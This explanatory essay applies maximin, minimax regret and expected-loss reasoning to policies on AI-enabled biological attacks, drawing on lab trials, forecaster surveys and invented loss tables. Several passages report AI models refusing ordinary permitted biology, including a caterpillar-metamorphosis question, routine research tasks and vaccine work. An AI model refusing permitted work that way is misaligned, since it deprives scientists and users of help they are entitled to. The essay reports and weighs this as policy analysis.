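# Maximin, minimax regret and robust decision rules applied to AI-enabled biological risk

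## The disputed probability of an AI-enabled biological attack

Decision theory is the study of how to choose between options when their results depend on facts the chooser does not know. The standard method is to assign a probability to every possible situation and choose the option with the best average result. Maximin, minimax regret and a family of "robust" methods are ways to choose without those probabilities, and people tend to use them when they cannot agree on what the probabilities are.

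The possibility of an AI-enabled biological attack is such a case. Governments and AI companies already have to decide who may use the most capable models for advanced biology, whether developers may publish models that anyone can download, and how closely makers of synthetic DNA must check their customers. They have to decide while well-informed people disagree by factors of a hundred or more about how likely a disaster is.

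AI-enabled biological risk is the chance and scale of harm from biological attacks that AI systems make easier to carry out or more harmful. A very unlikely attack can therefore be a large risk, and people who agree on the chance of an attack can still disagree about the risk. Uplift is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do with other available tools, in practice mostly a search engine.

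### Motive, skill and the historical record

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues in an essay discussed in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to people who are malicious but otherwise average. If enough of them have an easy way to kill millions, he says, one eventually will. He adds that people who already have the expertise might cause destruction on a larger scale than before.

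The historical record is reassuring, but it cannot by itself settle how likely an AI-enabled attack is. Transformer points out that the United States trains nearly 10,000 new PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. If attacks are rare because few people are willing to carry them out, making the skills easier to acquire would change little. But the few people who were willing in the past mostly lacked the skills, and AI might now provide them.

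Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI gives a different reason for calm in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. An attack requires many steps to succeed in sequence. If there are seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is less than 1%. Olvera thinks AI helps substantially with only the earliest steps, and that the rest are physical and manual.

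Small improvements across the steps also multiply. If AI help raised each of those seven chances from 50% to 60%, the whole chain would still succeed only about 3% of the time, but that is roughly three and a half times as often as before. If AI perfected a single step and left the others unchanged, the chance of success would only double. These numbers are illustrative, but they help explain why people often talk past one another. Some focus on the total probability, which stays low, while others focus on the increase, which may be substantial.

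### A laboratory trial that both sides cite

The best direct evidence on novices comes from a randomized trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading large language models (LLMs) of summer 2025, without the usual safety classifiers. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a stocked laboratory on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

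Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that LLM access multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The LLM group also tended to get further before stopping. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the LLM group completed the step.

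These results give sceptics considerable support. AI access produced no extra completions, even though the models ran without classifiers and nobody had to acquire materials or set up a laboratory. Even the pooled estimate makes an effect much above 2.6 unlikely.

The trial gives equal support to people who are worried. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core sequence, and a doubling lies well within the interval. They also warn against treating the result as an estimate of worst-case risk from frontier systems, because the trial used models from mid-2025.

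The trial supports a fairly narrow claim, that the LLMs of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. Its data cannot distinguish an uplift of 1.4 from an uplift of 2.5, which could justify rather different policies.

Much then depends on why the LLM group did so poorly. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by doing laboratory work and seldom write down. This fits with both groups naming YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. But researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and found another cause, which was that the models had frequently given wrong advice. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, November 2026).

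Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. If they are right, the trial's reassuring result will not hold for long. Still, no one can tell from a transcript whether a novice would have succeeded in the lab with better advice, which is the question in dispute.

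### Rising scores on virology tests

AI models' scores on written tests have risen much faster than any results measured in the laboratory. The best known of these tests is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which poses practical troubleshooting problems. In its multiple-response format, a test-taker picks the correct statements from a list of four to ten and gets no credit for the question if they make any mistake.

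In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on test questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities. In May 2026, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the test, while leading experts who had taken portions of it averaged 22%. The newest figures are for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave scores for 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test. The best model scored 56.4%, while experts had scored 21.1%.

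The versions differ, so these figures are not strictly comparable over time. But in each comparison, the best models scored roughly two and a half times as high as the experts or more, and by late 2026 that was true of models that no company could withdraw from circulation.

Reflection AI cautions that the test does not assess laboratory execution or how much a model improves a user's performance, which limits what such scores show about attacks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that benchmarks measure progress in AI methods, but people keep mistaking them for measures of usefulness. The bar exam, for example, rewards recall of subject matter, which language models are good at, and mostly leaves out the harder parts of practising law.

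The virology results partly bear them out. Novices who took the test with an LLM's help scored only 28%, by the Hindustan Times account, about half of what the models manage alone. Untrained users evidently fail to draw on much of the models' capability. LLMs still help them with computer-based work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, cites an experiment on eight sets of such tasks in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The review describes the evidence on laboratory work as mixed. As of late 2026, it seems fairest to say that LLMs clearly improve novices' performance on computer-based tasks, but that the evidence about their effect on laboratory work is weak, imprecise and ageing.

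### What the forecasters said

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) is the largest survey of expert opinion on the risk of an AI-enabled biological attack. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI reached certain capabilities, and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

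The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesize influenza. Adding protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders to the influenza scenario lowered the estimate to 0.4%. Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. Working with SecureBio, the institute found that o3 had already matched them by April 2025.

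Forecasters' estimates varied widely around the median. In a follow-up survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters before and after the results of the laboratory trial came in. Before the results came in, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. The upper quartile was therefore 200 times the lower quartile.

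The same people had expected much more from the LLMs. Their median forecast was that 27% of the LLM group would finish the core tasks, against 12% of the internet group. Virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 40% and 30%. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The results for novices surprised them but changed their estimates of outbreak risk only a little, which makes sense if they think novices in a laboratory account for a modest part of that risk.

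None of these numbers is the probability of an AI-enabled attack, because Parry and colleagues count accidental releases as human-caused, and an outbreak can be deliberate without AI having mattered. The estimates are also hard to reconcile. The median expert in the first survey put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI then did so, but the follow-up survey, which began only after August 2025, still produced an estimate of 0.3%. The surveys had different respondents and question wording, so this doesn't prove inconsistency, but it does suggest that people's estimates for a hypothetical AI capability are a poor guide to what they will believe once AI has it.

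### Expected loss and deep uncertainty

A policymaker with an agreed probability of attack could compare options by expected loss, the average of an option's losses weighted by the probability of the situation in which each occurs. The forecasts only loosely constrain this figure.

The scale of an outbreak matters as much as its probability. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that a certain rise in AI capability might increase the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.5-percentage-point increase gives a toll of around two million per epidemic, twenty times the threshold in the surveys. The table combines both sizes of outbreak with the forecasts.

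| Forecast for 2028 | Yearly chance | Expected deaths, if an outbreak kills 100,000 | Expected deaths, if it kills 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues, lower quartile | 0.005% | 5 | 100 |
| Parry and colleagues, median | 0.3% | 300 | 6,000 |
| Parry and colleagues, upper quartile | 1% | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 1,500 | 30,000 |

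Combining published numbers in an ordinary way can produce an estimate of either five or thirty thousand expected deaths a year. The higher figure would justify a great deal of inconvenience to legitimate science, while the lower would hardly justify minor paperwork.

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model that connects actions to results, or the value of the outcomes. AI-enabled biological risk easily meets the first condition. It probably meets the second too, since people disagree about how an attack would come about, depending on whether they stress motive, tacit knowledge or test scores. On the third, they also have to weigh slower medical research against deaths that may never happen.

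However, the label should not be permanent. Parry and colleagues found that the forecasters' opinions were notably closer after they saw the trial's results and one another's estimates. Some of this convergence may be conformity, but some is presumably learning, in which case more trials would shrink the disagreement further.

### Should anyone state a probability at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should stop relying on probability estimates like these. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that an estimate could be worth acting on if it came from a reference class or a tested model. A reference class is a set of similar past events whose frequency anyone can count, as an insurer counts car accidents. A tested model is the kind astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. They argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe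 have neither, which leaves only people's hunches expressed as numbers, and that because the event is so rare, nobody can build up a record that would show whose hunches deserve trust.

Their argument was about human extinction, and it loses some force when applied to biological attacks, a few of which have happened. The Centre for the Governance of AI based its estimate on a simple model that uses historical cases, expert judgement and reference classes. But the most important step, inferring how many more attacks would succeed from what AI can do, has no track record, and the report describes all its forecasts as highly uncertain. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which Kapoor co-wrote, described the research at the time as nascent and often speculative. The laboratory trial has since provided better evidence on one narrow part of the path from AI capability to a successful attack.

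Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, reply that an official who declines to estimate the probability of an attack still acts on an implicit estimate, and only shields it from criticism by leaving it unstated. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent an attack that costs 1,000. If a government that cares only about average losses rejects the safeguard, it is acting as if the chance of attack were below 0.1%, the point at which both choices have the same expected loss. If it adopts the safeguard, it is acting as if the chance were higher. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this idea its classic form in 1954, when he proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they assigned probabilities to events and maximised expected utility.

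The reply is convincing about inaction, because doing nothing has its own losses and not knowing the probability is no argument for it. It is a weaker defence of the numbers. The government's choice about the safeguard shows only whether it puts the probability above or below 0.1%, not whether it believes 0.2% or 20%. A committee whose members hold different beliefs may have no single probability to uncover. Savage's conditions are also disputed. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that many careful people prefer bets with known odds in a pattern that no single set of probabilities can reproduce, and that some of them stand by the preference after reflection.

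One can accept most of what both sides say. Every policy is a bet, and no probability estimate is reliable enough to justify one by itself. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, reasons this way in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. He says that nobody knows exactly how fast the capabilities will advance or who will first try to exploit them, but that the time to build preventive infrastructure is now. That conclusion may well be right, but it does not follow from ignorance alone. It also requires a rule for making decisions without reliable probabilities.

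### The rules on offer

Each candidate rule uses a list of options and a list of states. A state is a way the world might be that affects the result but does not depend on the option chosen.

- Maximin picks the option whose worst result is least bad.
- Minimax regret measures how much worse each option does in a state than the best option for that state, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.
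- Info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate and a limit on acceptable loss, and favours the option that stays within the limit even if the estimate is badly wrong.
- Robust Decision Making, a method from RAND, tests policies across many simulated futures to find the conditions under which each one fails, so that people can repair the policy or choose another.
- The preference for "no-regret" measures is a preference for steps that leave nobody worse off than inaction in any state, although people often use the phrase for anything cheap.

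## Setting out the options, the possible states and the losses

A decision table has a row for each option, a column for each state and a loss in each cell. The table below covers four policies on AI-enabled biological risk. Its numbers are invented and are not evidence about any real policy. Their order is realistic, in that stricter policies cost more and stop more attacks, but nobody has measured by how much.

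| Option | No capable attacker | Capable attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | 1,000 |
| Physical defences | 5 | 500 |
| Vetted access | 15 | 300 |
| Withholding the most capable models | 200 | 250 |

Losses combine harm and cost in made-up units, and lower is better. Physical defences are synthesis screening (checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them), disease surveillance, and countermeasures such as vaccines. Under vetted access, a developer lets only users it has checked use a hosted model's advanced biological capabilities, and filters everyone else's requests. Withholding keeps the most capable models from all outside users, for biology or anything else, so its cost is high.

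A capable attacker is someone who would carry out a mass-casualty attack with AI help if no new measures were in place. Each loss in that column is the cost of the policy plus the harm it fails to prevent, which is 5 plus 495 for physical defences, 15 plus 285 for vetted access, and 200 plus 50 for withholding. On these figures, physical defences prevent about half the harm, vetted access a little over 70%, and withholding 95%. A reader who finds any figure implausible can change it and redo the sums below in a few minutes.

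### Why the states must not depend on the choice

The seemingly more natural column labels, "attack" and "no attack", would wrongly make doing nothing the better option in both columns. Vetted access would have a loss of 15 without an attack and 1,015 with one, since a successful attack does the same damage under either option. Having no new measures would have losses of 0 and 1,000. The same reasoning would imply that nobody should lock their front door, because the lock is wasted money whether or not they are burgled, even though locks prevent some burglaries.

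The table is flawed because vetted access makes an attack less likely, so the choice of option affects which column occurs. Someone with agreed probabilities can correct this by giving each option its own probability of attack. Maximin and minimax regret use no probabilities, so the columns must be defined from the start as states that the choice doesn't affect.

The state "capable attacker" avoids the problem because the policy does not alter whether someone exists who would succeed if nothing changed. It affects what that person achieves, which changes the loss in the cell. A policy could also create attackers, for instance by advertising biology as a weapon. That harm would belong in the "no capable attacker" column, because such a person would not have attacked without the policy. The table treats this harm as zero.

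### Checking for dominance

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near-consensus among researchers that a decision maker should first discard dominated options, if finding them takes no effort or money. Discarding them requires no probabilities and few philosophical assumptions.

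The options run from best to worst in the order of the table if there is no capable attacker, and in the reverse order if there is one. No option can be discarded here, because each step towards a stricter policy does worse in one state and better in the other. The economists Dominitz and Manski say that from this point there is no single optimal way to proceed, only more or less reasonable ones.

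Real safeguards do not always pass the test so easily. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 AI models protein-design requests in matched sets of three, differing only in how dangerous the target protein was. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions at telling benign requests from "dual-use" ones, which could serve research or harm, and it was no better at catching the dual-use ones. On this benchmark, at least, the earlier versions' safeguards appear to dominate Opus 4.7's.

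### Break-even probabilities

Let *p* be the probability that a capable attacker exists. The expected loss of each option is its cost plus *p* times the harm it fails to prevent.

| Option | Expected loss | Lowest when *p* is | Loss at *p* = 0.3% | Loss at *p* = 3% | Loss at *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 1,000*p* | below about 1% | 3.0 | 30.0 | 200 |
| Physical defences | 5 + 495*p* | about 1% to 4.8% | 6.5 | 19.9 | 104 |
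| Vetted access | 15 + 285*p* | 4.8% to 79% | 15.9 | 23.6 | 72 |
| Withholding | 200 + 50*p* | above 79% | 200.2 | 201.5 | 210 |

The break-even probability between two options is the extra cost of the stricter one divided by the extra harm it prevents. Physical defences cost 5 more than doing nothing and prevent 505 more harm, so their break-even probability is 5/505, or just under 1%. Moving from physical defences to vetted access costs another 10 and prevents another 210, which gives 4.8%. Moving from vetted access to withholding costs another 185 and prevents another 235, which gives 79%. Withholding has a much higher break-even probability because vetted access already prevents most of the harm at a fraction of the cost.

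A dispute about *p* changes the choice only if the estimates fall on opposite sides of a break-even point. Two people who put *p* at 0.005% and 0.5% disagree by a factor of a hundred, but both should choose no new measures. Two people at 10% and 70% should both choose vetted access. But people at 0.5% and 2%, who might think they roughly agree, should choose differently. If the table covered a single year, and the forecasts in Parry and colleagues' survey were about AI-enabled attacks, the upper quartile of 1% would only just reach the lowest break-even point, even though it was 200 times the lower quartile.

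Even when estimates straddle a break-even point, choosing the wrong option may add little to the expected loss if the true probability is close to that point. If *p* is really 1.2%, a government that chooses no new measures has an expected loss of 12.0, compared with 10.9 for physical defences. But if *p* is really 10%, the same choice has an expected loss of 100, compared with 43.5 for vetted access.

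All of this depends on the losses, which people also dispute. Doubling the cost of physical defences would double the point at which they break even with taking no new measures. An apparent disagreement about probability may be about what a safeguard costs or how well it works.

### Evidence for the attacker column

The entries in the "capable attacker" column have to be estimated from models, since no experiment can measure them directly. Steph Guerra, who heads work on AI and biology at RAND, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean having someone build a weapon.

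The most detailed is in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which Luca Righetti wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He considers only lone attackers, including groups of up to five, who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. He multiplies six estimates:

- the number of people with the relevant education and money
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
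- the share who could still do it in the real world, without being stopped
- the share who would want to
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the number of people the epidemic would kill

Righetti then supposes that AI crosses two thresholds. In a trial, it increases the share of science graduates who can produce an influenza virus by ten percentage points, and it helps them write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges rates satisfactory. With no new safeguards, he estimates, the number of people able to engineer a virus would rise from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise proportionally less, from 0.15% to about 1%, mainly because he thinks the newly capable people are less likely to want one than biology PhDs are. Expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year, a loss equivalent to about $100 billion.

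The lower figures in GovAI's online summary, 0.1% rising to 0.6%, are the median answers of eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters). The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before answering, so their agreement with him is weaker support than if they had worked independently.

He assumes that people without biology PhDs would be twice as likely to try if AI made success more likely. Dropping that assumption would cut the final probability by about two-fifths on his central values, and he describes the available evidence on motive as low.

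Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly chance runs from 0.15% to 13%. In a one-year version of the table, adding no new measures is best at the bottom of that range and almost exactly breaks even with physical defences in the middle, while vetted access is best at the top. So even if every loss in the table were correct, the best available estimate would be too uncertain to show which of these three options, out of the four, is best. The estimate also leaves out larger groups and states, and Righetti suggests treating it as a lower bound on the total risk.

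About a seventh of his final figure is risk that exists without AI. Filters on models don't reduce that risk, but synthesis screening and vaccines do. A table restricted to AI-enabled attacks therefore understates the value of physical defences.

The break-even points also depend on the size of the attack. Righetti estimates that a successful epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million, and values a life at $8.75 million, following a US government agency. If 1,000 units stood for 100,000 deaths, the 15-unit cost of vetted access would be about $13 billion, and vetted access would beat doing nothing once *p* passed 2.1%. If the attack killed 2.5 million people and vetted access still cost $13 billion, that break-even point would fall below 0.1%.

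### Evidence on the cost of blocking legitimate biology

The losses from restriction are easier to observe. For example, Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, and a less capable model answered them instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reported that users posted screenshots of the model refusing to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly.

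In August, Anthropic retrained the filter, and in its own tests the number of biology queries diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. It says the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. If that is right, much of the original loss to users added no protection and resulted from launching before the filter was ready. The remaining loss falls on professionals, because Anthropic still diverts queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Its verification programme gives life scientists more permissive access to some of its other models.

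The same episode gives a rough idea of the loss from withholding a model. Anthropic says that holding Fable 5 back until the safeguards were much better would have delayed general access by weeks or months. A US government export-control order on 12 June had a similar effect when it led the company to disable the model for a few weeks. A delay of that length presumably causes a much smaller loss than withholding a model for good, so an analyst should specify which of the two the row represents.

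Other developers' filters also block ordinary work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often. This is probably because most refusals came from filters that react to alarming words before the model has examined anything. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

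Wintermute and colleagues say that their routine tasks are similar to work that journals already publish but not perfectly safe, so 74% is not the share of harmless science lost. Most of the team's listed affiliations are with biotechnology companies, which stand to gain from looser filters. Still, their results are relevant to both cells of the vetted-access row. In the table, that policy stops over 70% of the harm, but no system they tested caught that share of the hidden hazards. However, an attacker would need many successful requests, and identity checks would stop some people before they made any, so 70% may still be achievable.

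Weidener and colleagues, who also work for a company with an interest in the matter, found that providers' refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. "Vetted access" therefore covers policies whose losses could differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on how well the developer builds the filter. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test that scores 52 models on two kinds of error, answering what they should refuse and refusing harmless biology. Filling in this row requires both scores for the same system.

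The loss from a refusal depends on what the answer was worth and whether the user could get it elsewhere, so a refusal rate alone doesn't measure it. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher who was trying to design a Lassa fever vaccine after a call from the Nigerian government describes how safeguards can restrict such work. If a refusal delays a vaccine, the loss could be considerable. But the loss was close to nothing in a case from a researcher's blog post, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis, while all the open-weight models in the comparison answered it. A molecular biologist graded the best two of those models above the older Claude model that did answer.

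That result comes from one question and one judge. If it is typical, filtering hinders scientists less but also protects less against attackers, because an attacker can switch models as easily as a scientist can.

### Common errors in setting up the table

Counting losses on only one side is probably the most frequent error. If an analyst leaves out the losses the policies cause, withholding dominates every other option because it lets through the least harm and appears to have no downside, while leaving out the attack makes "no new measures" dominate. Both analyses look rigorous because they reach a firm conclusion without needing a probability. An anonymous biologist, in cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, warns that Anthropic's approach could hold back the discovery of new therapies over several decades. Whatever one thinks of the forecast, delayed therapies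 belong in both the attacker and no-attacker columns of the table, because the delay harms society in either case.

Another error is to compare a probability over one period with costs over another. A 0.3% yearly chance becomes about 3% over ten years, which moves the best choice from no new measures to physical defences if the costs still cover only one year. If ten years of screening cost ten times as much as one, the break-even point also rises and the choice stays the same.

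Two columns may also be too few. Dominitz and Manski stress that the chooser has to specify the possible states in advance, so the method cannot allow for a state that nobody listed. Suppose a capable attacker could use an open-weight model as good as any hosted one. Vetted access would then prevent almost nothing, and its loss would be about 1,015, including its usual 15. The loss would be about 1,200 for withholding and still 500 for physical defences. Whether to add that column is a factual question, and it matters more than small changes to the numbers in the other columns.

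An analyst can also leave out a row. The table treats its four options as alternatives, but a government could combine them. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that physical checkpoints such as mandatory synthesis screening may hold up better than refusals as AI agents improve, and that a layered defence should include both. If physical defences and vetted access fail independently, combining them would cost 20 and let through about 141 units of harm (49.5% of 285), for losses of 20 and 161. That combination dominates withholding, and vetted access alone would no longer have the lowest expected loss at any probability.

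Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because someone skilled enough to get past a model's filters may also be good at deceiving a DNA supplier. If every attacker who beat vetted access also beat the physical defences, the combination would have losses of 20 and 305, and vetted access alone would dominate it. Anyone who adds the combined row therefore has to estimate how often the same attacker would beat both.

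## Applying maximin, which picks the least bad worst case

Maximin compares options only by their worst results. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it into a general method of deciding without probabilities, most fully in his 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*. If *L*(*a*, *s*) is the loss of option *a* in state *s*, the rule is to choose the *a* that minimizes the maximum of *L*(*a*, *s*) over all states *s*.

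The rule is called "maximin" when the table lists benefits, because it maximises the minimum benefit. When the table lists losses, the strict name is "minimax", because the rule minimises the maximum loss, but policy writers mostly use "maximin" for both. Minimax regret, which the next section covers, is a different rule.

The worst loss is 1,000 with no new measures, 500 with physical defences, 300 with vetted access and 250 with withholding, so maximin chooses withholding. Every option has its worst loss when there is a capable attacker, so in this table applying maximin amounts to assuming that one certainly exists. Withholding has the lowest expected loss only if the probability of a capable attacker is above 79%.

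### Small changes to the table that reverse the choice

Suppose withholding had a loss of 299 with a capable attacker, instead of 250. Maximin would still rank it above vetted access, accepting 185 more units of loss if there is no attacker to avoid one unit if there is. Minimizing expected loss would favor withholding only if the probability of an attacker were above about 99.5%. Maximin does take cost into account, because a policy's cost is part of its loss in the worst case, and it would rank withholding below vetted access if withholding cost more than 250. At any cost below that, it ranks withholding higher, however unlikely the attacker is.

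The choice also depends on how finely the table divides the outcomes. The loss of 300 for vetted access is an average. If an attack either fails completely or does 1,000 units of harm, the 285 units that vetted access lets through represent a 28.5% chance that the attack succeeds. A more detailed table would have a separate column for an attacker skilled enough to succeed under any of the four options. The losses in that column are 1,000, 1,005, 1,015 and 1,200, because every measure adds its cost and prevents nothing. These losses become the worst cases, so maximin picks the option of no new measures, which has the smallest loss.

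Both tables describe the same world, and the new column is legitimate because an attacker's skill does not depend on which policy the government chooses. Expected loss gives the same answer in both tables if the chances of success stay the same. Under maximin, however, any safeguard that costs something and might fail completely is worse than no safeguard. An analyst could avoid this result by using the simpler table, but its averages depend on the kind of probabilities that people adopt maximin to do without.

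Strict policies can also have very bad worst cases. Suppose a third state is a natural pandemic that AI could help to fight, for example by speeding up vaccine design. The invented losses are 600 for no new measures, 400 for physical defences, 450 for vetted access and 900 for withholding. Withholding has the largest loss because responders lack the best models, and physical defences have the smallest because surveillance and vaccines also work against natural outbreaks. Vetted access beats no new measures only if developers would give vetted scientists stronger biological tools than they would offer to everyone.

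| Option | Worst loss, original table | Worst loss, if an attacker may beat every measure | Worst loss, with a natural pandemic added to the original table |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Physical defences | 500 | 1,005 | 500 |
| Vetted access | 300 | 1,015 | 450 |
| Withholding | 250 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Maximin picks | Withholding | No new measures | Vetted access |

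Without the assumption about stronger tools, vetted access would have a loss of about 615 in the pandemic, and physical defences would win with 500. Each of the four options therefore wins under some version of the table, without any change in how likely people think an attack is. Anyone reading a maximin argument for a policy should therefore check which states it includes and whether the policy could make any of them worse.

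### The dispute over gain-of-function research

American officials considered maximin about a decade ago in a similar dispute over gain-of-function research. In that debate, the term meant research that makes pathogens more transmissible or more harmful, usually to understand how pandemics might start. In 2012 two teams published experiments that produced strains of H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters expected better surveillance and vaccines, while critics feared an accident or a weapon. In 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice.

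The experts disagreed even more widely than they now do about AI. The bioethicist Michael Selgelid reports the main estimates in *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), which the National Institutes of Health commissioned for the board. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, calculated that with his precautions a laboratory would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years.

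Selgelid compares the decision rules with an invented example about H5N1 research. If nobody does the research, there is a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people, which gives 10 million expected deaths. The research leaves that chance at 10%, but half the time it produces control measures that reduce the toll to 40 million, so expected deaths from a natural pandemic fall to 7 million. It also creates a 1.1% chance of a pandemic through accident or misuse, which adds 2.66 million expected deaths and brings the total to 9.66 million. Most of the added expected deaths come from a 0.1% chance of releasing a strain more dangerous than any that would have arisen naturally, which would kill 1 billion or 2.5 billion people.

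The research therefore lowers expected deaths. Maximin still rules it out, because the worst case is 2.5 billion deaths with the research and 100 million without it. The reduction in expected deaths would also disappear if the chance of the worst outcome were 0.074% instead of 0.06%. No one could measure a difference that small, so people have reason to distrust the calculation.

Selgelid has some sympathy with maximin. He describes a bet on one roll of a die, in which the player loses $100,000 on a six and wins $20,001 on anything else. The player gains 83 cents on average, yet almost everyone would think the bet reckless, and maximin rejects it. But he thinks the rule goes too far, because it ignores the benefits given up, how likely the worst cases are, and how far apart they are. It would forbid a study that was very likely to do enormous good if the study's worst case, though extremely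 improbable, was slightly worse than the worst case without it.

He concludes that a good expected result, a tolerable worst case and a chance of the best possible outcome are all legitimate aims, and that their weights depend on the situation. Avoiding the worst case might matter more when the stakes are high, and the expected result might matter more when the stakes are low or the bet can be repeated. He adds that in a democracy the weights should reflect the public's attitude to risk.

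This seems right, but it won't settle a case like the four-option table, where expected loss and maximin disagree. Selgelid accepted this limit when he addressed the board in January 2016. In his slides, included in NSABB's *Examination of Ethical Issues Associated with Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), he warned members not to expect a formula, because someone would always have to exercise judgement.

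The board's working group took a similar view. Its draft report of May 2016, NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), considered maximin along with several other strategies. The group noted that every technology can conceivably lead to bad outcomes, so strict use of the rule would mean great caution about science in general. It then built its recommendations from other approaches:

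- A threshold: only research likely to create a pathogen that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent should need the extra review.
- Risk-benefit analysis: reviewers should weigh each study's risks against its benefits, though the group thought a strict calculation was probably impossible.
- Precaution and control of location: funded studies should reduce their risks and take place only in laboratories that have shown they can do the work safely.
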